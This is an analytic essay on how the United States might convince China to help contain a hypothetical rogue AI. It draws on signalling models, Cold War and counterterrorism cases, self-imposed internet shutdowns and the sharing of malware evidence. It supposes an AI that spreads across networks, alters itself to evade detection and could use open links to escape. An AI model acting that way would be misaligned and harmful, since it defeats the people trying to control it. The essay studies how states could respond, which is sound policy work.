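The first round has weight w relative to the second, usually less than 1 but sometimes more, and w determines whether cooperating in the first round is informative. Let t be the chance that the other player is benign. A hostile player who defects at once gets 2wt, and nobody trusts it afterwards. If it cooperates first to gain trust, it gets w(2t − 1) in the first round and 2t from betraying the other player in the second. Defecting at once is better when w is at least 2t. A benign player gets w(3t − 1) + 2t by cooperating and wt by defecting, so when t is below one half it cooperates as long as w is at most 2t/(1 − 2t). Between those two limits, only benign players cooperate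 in the first round, so their choices reveal which players are benign.

The window runs from 0.4 to about 0.67 when t is 0.2, and from 0.2 to 0.25 when t is 0.1. Kydd concludes that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. This holds algebraically, but the window gets very narrow as trust falls, and two governments would have to find it without agreeing on the numbers.

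As the model predicts, reassurance in the laboratory worked best when the first round had medium stakes. But the effect was much smaller than the model implies, and benign pairs often ended up competing anyway. Players who started with less trust were also substantially less likely to cooperate, whereas Kydd's model implies that low trust only calls for a smaller first step. This is discouraging for an emergency request because the rival has to make the big decision straight away, so any first round would have to happen in the years before the outbreak.

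Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, studied why the same gesture convinces some people and not others. They ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their view of Iran, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart.

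This is a problem for the formula in the previous section, which assumes that everyone multiplies their odds by the same likelihood ratio. Suppose one Chinese official starts with a 0.3 chance that Washington is sincere and a colleague starts with 0.6. If both believe that a signal is 9.5 times as likely to come from a sincere requester, they end up closer together, at about 0.80 and 0.93. But if the more suspicious official thinks it is only 3 times as likely, he ends up at 0.56, and the gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.37. With an acceptance threshold of 0.8, the two officials would then give opposite advice.

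### How far volunteers speak for leaders

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a rare experiment on people who hold power, in this case members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a threat more credible to the legislators, as they did to the public. The legislators differed considerably from one another, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained the differences, while their military and political experience did not.

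That is some reason to think ordinary volunteers are a fair guide to the direction of an effect, and not to assume seasoned officials are free of the habits Kertzer and his colleagues found in the public. Whether Beijing believed a signal might depend on which officials happened to assess it.

The experiments are a much poorer guide to the size of the effect. None of them tested Chinese or Russian officials. The respondents in Quek's online experiments had nothing to lose if they were wrong, and he deliberately left out real countries so that national loyalties and old grudges would not affect the answers, although both would be present in an actual emergency. Leaders also have intelligence services to check claims and colleagues to argue with. These might help them read signals better than online respondents do, or might give them better arguments for what they already think.

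### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985 to 1989

Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reassure the West over almost five years, with steps of very different cost. In the summer of 1985, a few months after becoming Soviet leader, he stopped nuclear tests unilaterally and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, regarding the offer as propaganda and pointing out that the Soviets had just finished a busy round of testing. Gorbachev continued the pause for a year and a half but changed few minds in Washington.

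Mikhail Gorbachev made a larger concession in December 1987, when he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy about 1,850 missiles and let American inspectors watch, while the United States agreed to destroy about 850. Two months later Gorbachev announced a date for withdrawing Soviet troops from Afghanistan. Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, bet a State Department colleague $25 that the withdrawal wouldn't happen, and later had to pay. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan told a reporter that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another time.

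On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men within two years. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and to remove 10,000 tanks from Europe, without asking for anything in return. George H. W. Bush took office six weeks later. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance, and the administration spent months reviewing its policy. The scepticism was reasonable, because even after the cuts the Soviet bloc would have far more tanks in Europe than NATO, and a leader with a failing economy might want time to recover before resuming the contest.

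Soviet inaction finally won over most of Bush's team. During 1989 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe while several hundred thousand Soviet troops in the region stayed in their barracks. By the time the two leaders met at Malta in December, Bush was ready to treat Gorbachev as a partner. A hostile leader might have given up some surplus tanks to gain time, but it is hard to see why he would have let go of Eastern Europe, which he could recover only by war.

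Scholars disagree about how much the Soviet Union's costly acts reassured the United States. Kydd counts the missile treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the troop cuts and the restraint of 1989 as signals that a hostile Soviet Union would not have sent. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Knowing the Adversary*, finds that Reagan and his secretary of state relied heavily on their personal meetings with Gorbachev, while the intelligence agencies concentrated on Soviet military capabilities. If she is right, people in the same government were relying on different signals. A requester that closes its cloud regions would then impress the analysts who track such things and perhaps nobody else.

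### The Liberty message, June 1967

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, and killed 34 of the crew. At first nobody in Washington knew who had done it. The US Sixth Fleet was in the Mediterranean with two aircraft carriers, Soviet warships were shadowing it, and Egypt had already accused American pilots of bombing its airfields. If American aircraft flew towards the fighting, Moscow might conclude that the United States was entering the war.

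In June 1967, Israel told the United States that it had attacked the USS Liberty by mistake. About three hours after the attack began, President Johnson sent a message to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline, a teletype link the two governments had set up in 1963. He wrote that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error and that the carrier Saratoga was sending aircraft to the scene only to investigate. He asked Kosygin to let the right people know. Kosygin answered within about an hour that he had passed the message to President Nasser of Egypt.

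Johnson's message was cheap talk in the strict sense, since a president who intended to join the war could have sent the same words. But the Soviet ships could see where the aircraft went. Two days earlier, Johnson had answered the Egyptian accusation by reminding Kosygin that Moscow knew where the American carriers were. The Soviets would have discovered a lie on 8 June once the planes arrived over Egypt, and it would have destroyed trust in the hotline, which both governments needed that week.

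Kosygin's reply doesn't prove that he believed Johnson, because passing a message to Nasser committed him to nothing. Still, no one has documented Moscow taking any action out of alarm at the flights. Kosygin only had to wait, and he could have changed his mind at once if the aircraft had attacked. An emergency request, in contrast, asks a rival to act before seeing how the requester behaves.

### The warning before the Crocus City Hall attack, March 2024

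On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow warned Americans that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and told them to avoid crowds for 48 hours. American officials also warned the Russian government privately, under a policy that requires US intelligence agencies to alert the intended victims of an attack. Officials later told the Washington Post that the US had named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow, as a possible target.

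The 48 hours passed without an attack. On 19 March, President Putin told leaders of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that the Western statements about possible terrorism were provocative and resembled "outright blackmail" intended to frighten Russian society. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall. The Islamic State claimed the attack, and Putin suggested that Ukraine had been involved.

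The FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, said afterwards that the American information had been general and that his service had acted on it. He had an obvious reason to say both things, but if he was telling the truth, what Putin told the FSB in March did not match what it was already doing. The acceptance threshold could explain this mismatch. Suppose that a government loses 1 by putting extra police at concerts if the warning is a trick, and gains 50 on average by taking a sincere warning seriously. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2 percent, so precautions are worthwhile even for a government that thinks the Americans are almost certainly lying. Publicly admitting that the Americans might be helping had a separate, political downside for Putin, two years into a war that he blamed on them. A rival that denounces an emergency request might still quietly carry out the less burdensome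 parts of it, especially if the request came privately.

Russia had accepted a similar warning before. In December 2017 Putin called President Trump to thank him for CIA information about a planned attack in St Petersburg. The Kremlin said the information had been enough to find and detain the suspects. The 2017 and 2024 warnings had the same sender, receiver and type of danger, but they are hard to compare because two other things changed at once. The earlier information was good enough to lead the police to particular people, and Russia had not yet launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

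### What differed between the cases

| Case | Could the receiver check the claim? | What would believing it cost? | What did the receiver already think? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev's concessions, 1985–89 | Yes, over months and years | Weaker defences, but gradually | Most officials in Washington suspected a tactic | Reagan softened by 1988, and Bush's team in 1989 |
| Liberty message, 1967 | Yes, almost at once | Very little, since Moscow only had to wait | Wary of the US, but able to watch its fleet | Moscow passed it on and did not react to the flights |
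| St Petersburg warning, 2017 | Yes, by finding the suspects | Some police work | Relations were poor, but the services still cooperated | Arrests and public thanks |
| Crocus City Hall warning, 2024 | Only in part | Some police work, plus political embarrassment | The US was helping Russia's enemy in a war | Putin dismissed it in public, and the FSB says it took precautions |

Four cases can't show which of these factors matters most, particularly since they are famous and the quiet warnings that worked have probably left less of a record. They do suggest that a receiver may reject a warning even when believing it would require little. The Crocus warning required less of Russia than any emergency request would, and Putin still treated it as an attack. A hostile relationship mattered less where the receiver could check the claim quickly.

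An emergency request combines the difficulties of several past cases. Beijing might be unable to check the American account of the outbreak before the outbreak spread to China, just as Moscow could only partly check the American warning in 2024. Believing the account would mean lowering China's defences, as believing Gorbachev meant lowering NATO's. Western governments had years to decide whether to believe Gorbachev, but Beijing would have one night.

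### Whether one government can know another's intentions

Offensive realists, among them the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, would not expect Washington to convince Beijing. In their view, no higher authority can rescue a state that guesses wrong, and no state can be confident of another's intentions, so a prudent government acts as if its rivals were hostile. Yoder and Haynes describe the realists' objection to costly signals as a "Goldilocks problem". When governments feel insecure, friendly gestures are too dangerous even for those that mean well, but when exploiting others is hard, hostile governments also make friendly gestures while they wait for a better opportunity. A Chinese realist would probably see a night when China switches off its own networks as that opportunity.

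Yoder and Haynes reply that if well-meaning states are likelier than hostile ones to make some gesture, the gesture is evidence of good intentions, and a rational government can't ignore that evidence by always assuming the worst. Other critics of realism add that refusing to cooperate is also risky, since it guarantees hostility with a state that may have been harmless. But a realist can accept all of this and still refuse the request if he fears the worst case enough to set the threshold at 0.99.

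Realists can also claim some support from the end of the Cold War. Bush's team was not convinced by Gorbachev until the Soviet Union was losing its hold on Eastern Europe, which weakened it whatever he intended. But the Soviet Union still had its army and nuclear weapons at the end of 1989, and Western leaders had already stopped acting as though Gorbachev meant to use them.

Reassurance theorists such as Kydd and Charles Glaser hold that costly acts do reveal intentions, because cooperation requires a hostile state, but not a benign one, to give up a chance to exploit others. Kydd writes that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The laboratory results support the mechanism but suggest that this claim is too confident. Yoder, like Patell and Guest, warns that a state's good behaviour may not outlast a shift in power. Western sceptics therefore had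 grounds to doubt Gorbachev, who was cooperating when the Soviet Union was weak.

Yoder also points out that a receiver often can't tell which of the sender's goals a friendly act reflects. If Washington made a sacrifice that proved it wanted to stop a rogue AI, Beijing would still learn nothing about American aims over Taiwan.

Psychologists of perception doubt that a signal has a fixed meaning that the sender can calculate in advance. Kertzer and colleagues argue that people accept information that fits their general beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't, so a successful signaller has to know something about the receiver's outlook. The Knesset study supports this, as does the fact that Reagan and Bush's advisers judged much the same Soviet record differently. But the Iran deal was a bitterly partisan issue in the United States, so respondents may have been repeating their party's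 position. People also change their minds when the evidence is strong enough, as Scowcroft did.

An official can also dismiss a signal without being biased. If he thinks American planners could easily tolerate losing their cloud regions for a night, he should give the closure little weight under the ordinary rules of probability. He and a colleague who trusts the signal disagree about what a deceiver would be willing to do, and both can be rational. From the outside, his reasoning looks the same as prejudice. Washington could try to distinguish the two by asking Chinese officials, in calm times, what evidence they would accept. If they later rejected the evidence they had named, they would at least have to explain to each other why it no longer counted.

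## Disconnecting one's own networks first

If American diplomats asked Beijing in calm times what would make an emergency request credible, a likely answer is that the Americans should go first. Washington would be asking China to cut links and close data centres, so it could first do the same to some of its own. The case for doing this assumes that the act is expensive, that Beijing can see it, that Washington can't easily fake it, and that a government planning an attack would be less willing to do it. How well these assumptions hold depends on what Washington cuts or closes.

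### What a state can cut, and how fast

The best-documented recent example is Iran, whose government cut about 90 million people off from the internet on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests. Nearly all of Iran's foreign traffic passes through a state telecoms company, TIC, while a second gateway mostly serves universities. In *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, Madory (2026) reconstructed the day from traffic records at Kentik, the network-monitoring company where he works. At 11:42 UTC, TIC began withdrawing its routing announcements for IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, which carries under 1 percent of Iran's traffic. The rest of the traffic started falling at 16:30 and had all but stopped by 18:45, so a government that controlled the gateways needed a little over two hours to cut off nearly all traffic.

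The United States has no such gateways. Vermeer suggests that it might isolate itself from the rest of the world if every American backbone provider withdrew its routing announcements, but the government would have to compel them all at once. Monitoring systems would detect so large a change and might reverse it automatically. Using the domain name system would be too slow, since many servers keep copies of its records and most lookups would fail only after about a day. Cutting physical connections would mean sending people to many sites to unplug cables, and satellites and private lines would still work. Vermeer was asking how to shut down the internet worldwide, which is harder than cutting off one country, but a president would face the same obstacles at home.

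The law might be an even more awkward obstacle. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how far it covers the internet. A president who relied on it would be proclaiming a threat of war while trying to convince Beijing that he wasn't planning a war. It would be better if the companies agreed to the cut voluntarily, or if Congress had already passed a separate law.

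The table compares four things Washington could cut. The times are rough guesses for a government that has prepared.

| What Washington cuts | Who has to act | How long it takes | What China could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| International links | Cable and backbone companies | Hours | Traffic from the United States stops |
| Routing announcements | Backbone companies and thousands of smaller networks | Minutes for one network, hours for most | American addresses vanish from public routing tables |
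| Selected data centres | The cloud companies that run them | Minutes to disconnect, hours to power down | Services in those buildings stop answering |
| Its own offensive cyber infrastructure (the servers and hidden access that its hackers use) | Military and intelligence agencies | Minutes | Almost nothing |

### What a shutdown costs

Most published estimates of the economic loss from a shutdown come from NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, which builds on methods from the Brookings Institution and an African policy centre. The tool calculates the loss for a shutdown of a given length from the size of a country's economy, the number of internet users and how much the economy depends on the internet. NetBlocks, an internet-monitoring organisation, calls the results rough estimates.

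This method puts the loss from Uganda's shutdown around its January 2026 election at $3.8 million a day and the loss from Iran's at $37.4 million a day, according to Context's *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026). By May, Iran had been offline for 88 days, at a direct cost of nearly $3.3 billion by the same method, according to Iran International's *خسارت ۸۸ روز قطعی اینترنت در ایران*. An official of Iran's chamber of commerce put the indirect losses at a further $70 to 80 million a day. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* puts that year's worldwide losses at $19.7 billion, including $11.9 billion in Russia. Top10VPN reviews tools for getting around such restrictions, so it has a commercial interest.

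An American internet shutdown would cost far more. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that Atlas VPN, which sold VPN services, used the NetBlocks calculator to estimate a loss of about $11 billion a day.

That figure could be far too high or far too low. Al Jazeera's *24 ساعة بلا إنترنت* reports that the calculator gives $53.2 million a day for Pakistan, while a national research institute estimated about $4.5 million. People also catch up on some of what they missed. Reguant's *Zero Energy Day* found that economic activity in Chile fell by 34.4 percent on the day of a nationwide blackout, but the country recovered nearly half of the loss over the following days. If an internet shutdown worked the same way, a day offline would cost the United States closer to $6 billion. But a simple calculator may also miss what happens when hospitals, payments and deliveries fail together,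 and no country as dependent on online services as the United States has ever switched them all off.

Even so, the sum is small compared with the stakes of a war. A week at $11 billion a day would come to $77 billion, or about a quarter of one percent of annual American output. Recent technical failures, including one at Microsoft, have cost the country more than $6 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). A shutdown might not be worth the money to a government that wanted a night's access to Chinese files, but it would be to one that hoped to win a war over Taiwan.

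It also matters which government disconnects its networks. The digital rights group Access Now and its partners counted at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, according to Vodafone, and *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) describes shutdowns as a routine measure. Some governments impose them to stop pupils cheating in exams. A rival would learn little from a shutdown by a government that regularly accepts the loss for smaller reasons. The US government has never imposed a nationwide shutdown, so an American one would be more striking.

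### What Beijing could see

Outsiders can monitor a country's internet connection in several ways. Routing records list the blocks of addresses its networks are announcing. Outsiders can also probe the networks by sending small test messages to many addresses and counting the replies. Companies that carry traffic can measure how much of it comes from the country.

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) compared these sources and found that traffic and probing data showed broadly the same start and progression. Traffic fell almost to zero, and only about 3 percent of probes got an answer. But about 98 percent of Iran's IPv4 addresses remained in the routing records, because the authorities blocked traffic at the country's edge and left most route announcements in place. Someone who watched only the routing records would have missed most of the shutdown.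 Iran had used the same method in June 2025, when it cut its international traffic by about 90 percent without withdrawing routes.

A shutdown on this scale would be hard to fake, because Washington would have to fool several independent monitors in different countries, using different methods. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (2026) dates the first sign of the January shutdown to 11:50 UTC, eight minutes after the time Madory gives. Beijing wouldn't need to trust any of these monitors, since Chinese carriers would see the traffic stop on their own equipment.

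But outside observers would see only that most traffic had stopped. Iran kept its routes so that it could let approved users through. *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory 2026) reports that after a second shutdown, on 28 February, the remaining traffic was less than 1 percent of normal. Madory could watch it rise and fall, but he could only infer who was using it. One percent of American traffic would be more than enough for every military hacker in the country. Withdrawing the routes, as Egypt did in 2011, stops this remaining traffic too, because nobody outside can reach the addresses. Even then, a deceiver could attack from servers it had rented in other countries and reach them by satellite or private line.

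Outsiders also can't see why a network has gone offline. Since January, one Iranian oil and gas company had been disconnecting itself every evening and returning at eight in the morning. Iran's state broadcaster, which had been a target of airstrikes, went offline for 17 hours on 1 and 2 March, and it could have been bombed or have disconnected on purpose. Beijing might likewise wonder whether an American outage was a sacrifice, an accident or the work of the AI. Washington could remove most of that doubt by announcing in advance, for example, that three named cloud regions would go offline at 02:15. This would also help authenticate the call, since few people could cause such an outage, though a rogue AI that controlled those regions could too.

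### Why an attacker might disconnect too

The main objection concerns the fourth premise. A country that has cut its links is harder to hit in retaliation, so disconnecting would also be a sensible preparation for a cyberattack.

Governments do disconnect their own networks for defense. In June 2025, during its war with Israel, Iran told civilians that a nationwide blackout was necessary to prevent Israeli cyberattacks, as reported in Bloomberg's *Iran Shuts Down Internet in Bid to Tackle Mounting Cyber Attacks* (2025). A government spokeswoman added that the enemy was controlling drones through the network, according to ThaiCERT's *Iran Shuts Down Nationwide Internet Access to Counter Cyberattacks from Israel* (2025). The Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks shutdowns, found that the restrictions lasted 11 days and 22 hours. Iran may have had other motives, since it had also shut down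 networks during protests in 2019 and 2022. Iran was the country under attack, but an attacker who expected a counterattack would have the same reason to disconnect.

In the earlier example, where compliance was worth 100 to a sincere requester and 60 to a deceiver, a signal that cost 70 kept the deceiver out by a margin of only 10. A shield worth more than 10 would bring it in. A sincere requester gets a side benefit as well, because the cut slows the AI down. If S is the value of the shield to the deceiver and K is the value of containment to the sincere requester, only the sincere requester will make the cut when the damage C satisfies

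60 + S < C < 100 + K

With S at 40 and K at 20, the damage would have to be between 100 and 120. If the shield is worth 60, no cut, however large or small, will separate them.

Cutting only the international links is an even weaker signal. Domestic services keep running, so the damage is much lower than the $11 billion estimate, which assumes that everyone goes offline, while the protection against hackers abroad is almost as good. Iran has spent over a decade building a national network that can run without the outside world, and Madory, citing the Iranian digital rights expert Amir Rashidi, says this network is a way to make shutdowns cheaper. If Beijing made the request, officials in Washington could fairly discount a Chinese cut because most Chinese internet users already depend on domestic services.

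Cold War planners worried about the same ambiguity when they considered evacuating cities. Each side's city dwellers were in effect hostages, so a government that moved them to the countryside would lose less in a retaliatory strike. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, in *On Escalation* (1965), put evacuating about 70 percent of the population on rung 25 of a 44-rung ladder, above limited uses of nuclear weapons. When American officials made plans in the 1970s to move people out of likely target areas, supporters argued that the country needed to be able to match a Soviet evacuation. Critics replied that starting an evacuation might convince Moscow that an American strike was coming.

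Whether disconnection is reassuring depends on whether it would make fighting easier. Being expensive, easy to see and very hard to fake isn't enough, because an evacuation is all three and nobody treated it as a sign of good intentions.

The analogy overstates the danger. Evacuation offered some protection from the main weapon of the war people feared, but disconnection doesn't protect against missiles or against malicious code that Chinese hackers have already planted in American systems. Its protection would matter most to a government planning a purely digital attack, which would expect digital retaliation, and would be a minor benefit to one planning a full war.

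### Cuts that offer less protection

Washington might still find a form of disconnection that burdens an honest government and leaves it as exposed as before. The table compares four variants.

| Variant | Protection for an attacker | Can Beijing check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut civilian links | Strong | Yes, within hours | Doubles as preparation for war |
| Cut the access of military cyber units | None, and it removes a weapon | Hardly at all | Units can keep a hidden route |
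| Cut most links but leave a monitored one open | Somewhat reduced | Yes, for that link | Washington can close it at any moment |
| Shut down the AI's suspected host sites | Little or none | Partly | Washington picks the sites |

Cutting off the military's own hackers would be the best signal if Beijing could verify it, because a deceiver who wanted to hack Chinese networks that night would lose the means to do so. But these units work hard to hide their infrastructure, and code they planted months ago could act on a timer without any connection. A sincere government might also need its hackers. One of Vermeer's ideas for fighting a rogue AI is a "hunter/killer" program that would spread through networks and delete the AI, which would require advanced offensive cyber capabilities. Washington could be preparing such a tool while trying to show that it had disconnected its hackers.

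A monitored link to something valuable, such as a large bank's network, would leave China a way to retaliate. Chinese engineers could also watch the link for signs of an attack, and its sudden closure would be a warning, but the warning might come only minutes before the attack. The Iranian example shows that a link can look open in routing records while the network behind it blocks nearly everything, so the engineers would have to keep sending real traffic through it. The AI could also use the link to escape.

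Shutting down the suspected host sites best answers the shield objection, if Washington leaves the country's ordinary links open. American banks, power companies and government offices would remain as exposed to Chinese retaliation as before, so S would be close to zero. K would be high for a sincere government, because the closure would stop copies of the AI, but not for a hoaxer, which has no AI to stop. The shutdown would therefore be less of a burden for the honest sender, as in Spence's model. It would also deny an attacker computing power it might want for its own AI systems.

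A hoaxer could still send this signal with little sacrifice by choosing old or half-empty buildings and moving important work out of them first. Washington could reduce this problem by closing an American data centre of similar size and use for each Chinese one on its list, and by letting Beijing pick a few from a longer set of candidates. It would have to keep military sites out of that set, or China could use the choice to weaken American defences.

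Beijing would also find it hard to tell whether a data centre had been shut down or only disconnected. Its services would stop responding either way, but the machines in a disconnected centre could still be running. Satellite images of the cooling equipment might help, if weather and timing allow.

The U.S. government might not know which sites to close. The players in the exercise by Smith and colleagues wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, and said the United States had neither thought this through nor built the capability to do it. They also noted that the government would depend on network owners for information. The president could therefore offer this signal only if the cloud companies had already told him where the AI was running.

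Leaving the links open also has a drawback, because copies of the AI can keep spreading through them. Washington may have to choose between the cut that best contains the AI and the one that most reassures Beijing. None of these variants would reveal whether a government has padded its list.

### Whether self-harm proves intention

The novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, depicts an extreme case of proof by sacrifice. A mechanical fault sends a group of American bombers to attack Moscow, and nobody can recall them. The president calls the Soviet premier, Khrushchev, and has American officers help Soviet commanders shoot the bombers down. When it seems that one may get through, he promises to destroy New York if Moscow is lost. Moscow is destroyed, and he keeps his promise, although his wife is in New York.

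Sacrificing New York is about as costly as a signal can be, but it doesn't prove that the attack was an accident. A president who had ordered the attack and then lost his nerve would have the same reason to do it, which is to save every other American city from retaliation. The sacrifice is strong evidence that he doesn't want a full war now, but much weaker evidence of what he wanted that morning. It probably works mainly as compensation, because it leaves the two countries even whether or not the Soviet leaders believe his story.

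An American shutdown has the same limitation, since an ambitious deceiver would also give up a few billion dollars to get China to comply. The president's promise in the novel is a better model than the bombing. He makes it before anyone knows whether Moscow will survive and has to keep it only if the city is destroyed, much as a government would forfeit a deposit only if it abused the shutdown.

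The president's help with shooting down the bombers may be even better evidence. It is a far smaller sacrifice than a city, but a president who wanted the attack to succeed would have no reason to help. An emergency request would need a similar step, one that makes an attack on China harder. The novel also has a counterpart to the padded list. Although the fault is real and the president is honest, Groteschele, one of his civilian advisers, argues that the United States should exploit the accident and finish the war.

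All this is fiction, of course, and Burdick and Wheeler could make Khrushchev believe whatever the plot required.

### Keeping the caller on the line

Disconnecting could also cut the channel that carries the request, because much of the world's telephone traffic now travels over the same cables and equipment as internet traffic. In January 2026, Iran blocked international calls along with the internet, and its domestic phone services suffered too. If Washington closed its links before the conversation was over, Beijing might be left with an incomplete list of addresses and no one to ask about it. American silence just after a sudden disconnection would look much like the start of a war.

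Washington would also lose the ability to correct itself. If its analysts discovered an hour later that the AI was a criminal gang's software, it would need to tell Beijing at once. Vermeer notes that people would have to coordinate removing the AI without the internet, and governments would have to coordinate with each other without it too. The cut would also remove sources that Beijing could use to check the American account, such as news sites, public monitoring data and engineers at American companies.

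These problems are reasons to call first and disconnect afterwards, at a time named in the call. The line used for the call should run on equipment that the disconnection doesn't affect, and both governments should test it beforehand with the rest of the network switched off. They should also agree when the next call will come, so that Beijing knows how long a silence it can ignore.

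## Handing over malware samples, logs and other evidence

An American shutdown might convince Beijing that Washington is willing to suffer, but it would not show that an AI is loose. Chinese engineers would need hard evidence for that, such as a piece of malicious software. The shutdown is a costly signal, informative only because of the sacrifice, so it would lose its value if Beijing found out that the closed data centres were empty. Handing over evidence can also require a large sacrifice, but the software would be just as useful if Washington gave up nothing by sending it, because Chinese engineers could still run it and watch what it does.

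Paul Milgrom's 1981 economics paper *Good News and Bad News* describes a seller who can prove facts about a product but may choose which ones to reveal. Buyers who know that the seller has the proof take silence as a sign of poor quality, so the seller ends up revealing nearly everything. That result doesn't apply well to an emergency request, because Beijing wouldn't know what evidence Washington had, and Washington would have honest reasons to keep some of it back. Chinese officials therefore couldn't conclude much if Washington shared only a little. Even a large file could mislead them, since every item in it could be true while Washington had left out whatever pointed the other way.

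### What proof of the outbreak would change

In the earlier example, Beijing began with a 0.3 chance that Washington was sincere and needed 0.8. Suppose the other 0.7 consists of a 0.4 chance of a hoax with no outbreak and a 0.3 chance of a real outbreak with a padded list. If Washington hands over something that only a real outbreak could have produced, Beijing can rule out a hoax, and the chance of sincerity rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5.

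The proof also lowers the threshold, because Beijing no longer has to allow for an honest false alarm. That raises G, the gain from granting a sincere request, from 20 to 30. With L still at 80, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 80/110, or about 0.73. A further signal would then need a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, down from 9.3.

But the only deceivers left are governments with padded lists, and they would accept any sunk cost that a sincere government would accept. To catch them, Beijing needs evidence about the individual entries on their lists.

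### What Washington could hand over

The table sets out the main candidates. The times are rough guesses for a capable Chinese team that is already at work.

| Item | What the team could confirm alone | Time | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware sample (software that the AI leaves on machines it breaks into) | What the software does, and whether it is on Chinese machines | Hours | Who wrote it and who directs it |
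| Indicators of compromise (file names, web addresses and other traces of an infection) | Whether the traces appear in Chinese records | Hours to a day | Whether a clean result means safety or a poor list |
| Addresses of servers that host the AI | For servers in China, who rents them and what they are running | Hours | What the servers abroad are running |
| Agent transcripts (records of an AI agent's instructions, reasoning and actions) | Whether the actions match attacks in China's own logs | Hours, with AI help | Whether someone edited or withheld transcripts |
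| Fingerprints of model files (short codes computed from a file's contents) | Whether a file on a Chinese server is an exact copy of the one Washington means | Minutes, once the team has the file | What the model does, and whether altered copies exist |
| Patches (repairs for the flaws that the AI exploits) | Whether the repair blocks the attack | Hours to days | Whether the patch hides a new weakness |

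A malware sample reveals less about a rogue AI than about an ordinary virus, because a copy of a virus contains the whole threat, while an AI agent may reason on one machine and send commands to another. Engineers who find only a short control script on a victim's server could easily mistake it for the work of human hackers.

A fingerprint gives away almost nothing about the model, so Washington could send it freely. But changing a single byte of a file produces a different fingerprint, so an AI that had compressed or altered itself would no longer match. A match could also backfire, because many of the best freely downloadable models are Chinese. If the rogue AI were a copy of one of them, officials in Beijing might suspect that someone was trying to frame China.

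Patches require the most trust, because the Chinese would be installing code from the government that may be attacking them. Washington would do better to describe the flaw and let Chinese engineers, or the software's maker, write the patch.

Addresses are the best evidence for exposing a padded list, provided that Washington attaches a fingerprint or some other trace to each one. Chinese engineers could then inspect each machine before switching it off and refuse if they didn't find the trace, so the radar links would stand out. This only works if Washington knows where the copies are, and only for machines in China that the engineers can reach in time. It doesn't help with a request to cut undersea cables, which doesn't involve a particular machine.

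### What the evidence costs the sender

If American spies inside a Shanghai data centre's network find copies running there, giving China the address will prompt Chinese security officers to look for the spies. American officials could disguise the source by sending vaguer material, such as a block of addresses, but Chinese engineers would find that harder to check.

The flaws the AI exploits probably exist in American systems as well. If Washington describes one to Beijing, Chinese hackers might use it before American companies have fixed it. Telling the software's maker reduces this problem, because customers in both countries then get the fix at the same time. The OSCE states agreed in 2016 to encourage this kind of reporting.

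Ben Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, proposes that states disclose software flaws nobody else knows about as a sign of good faith. He argues that states break into each other's networks partly for defensive reasons, but a state that discovers a break-in can't tell it from preparation for an attack. Disclosing a flaw is both hard evidence and a costly signal. If Washington disclosed one to Beijing, Chinese engineers could confirm that the flaw is real, and Washington would lose a way into Chinese systems. That loss would hurt a government planning an attack that night more than an honest one.

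The weakness is that Beijing can't tell how many flaws Washington is keeping, and a government with fifty could spare one. A flaw the AI is already using would also be a poor choice, because it is no longer secret. To show good faith, Washington would also have to hand over flaws the AI hadn't found, ideally in equipment that Chinese networks rely on.

The material itself is also dangerous. In April 2017, hackers published an attack tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built, and within weeks other people had used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. Washington would see handing Beijing a working copy of the rogue AI as much worse, and would probably refuse. Chinese engineers could study how it behaves, but they would also have an advanced American model with a proven ability to break into computer systems.

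The United States has released malware samples before. In November 2018 US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force, began posting foreign malware on VirusTotal, a website where security companies scan and share suspicious files. Researchers linked the earliest files to a Russian hacking group. In February 2020 Cyber Command posted North Korean samples, and the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published analyses attributing them to the North Korean government.

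Anyone could download and test these files, including Chinese companies that would not take Cyber Command's word. But Cyber Command was exposing other governments' tools, so the postings don't show that Washington would give up its own. A public posting also alerts whoever is behind the malware, and a rogue AI could read VirusTotal too, so Washington might have to send the samples privately.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

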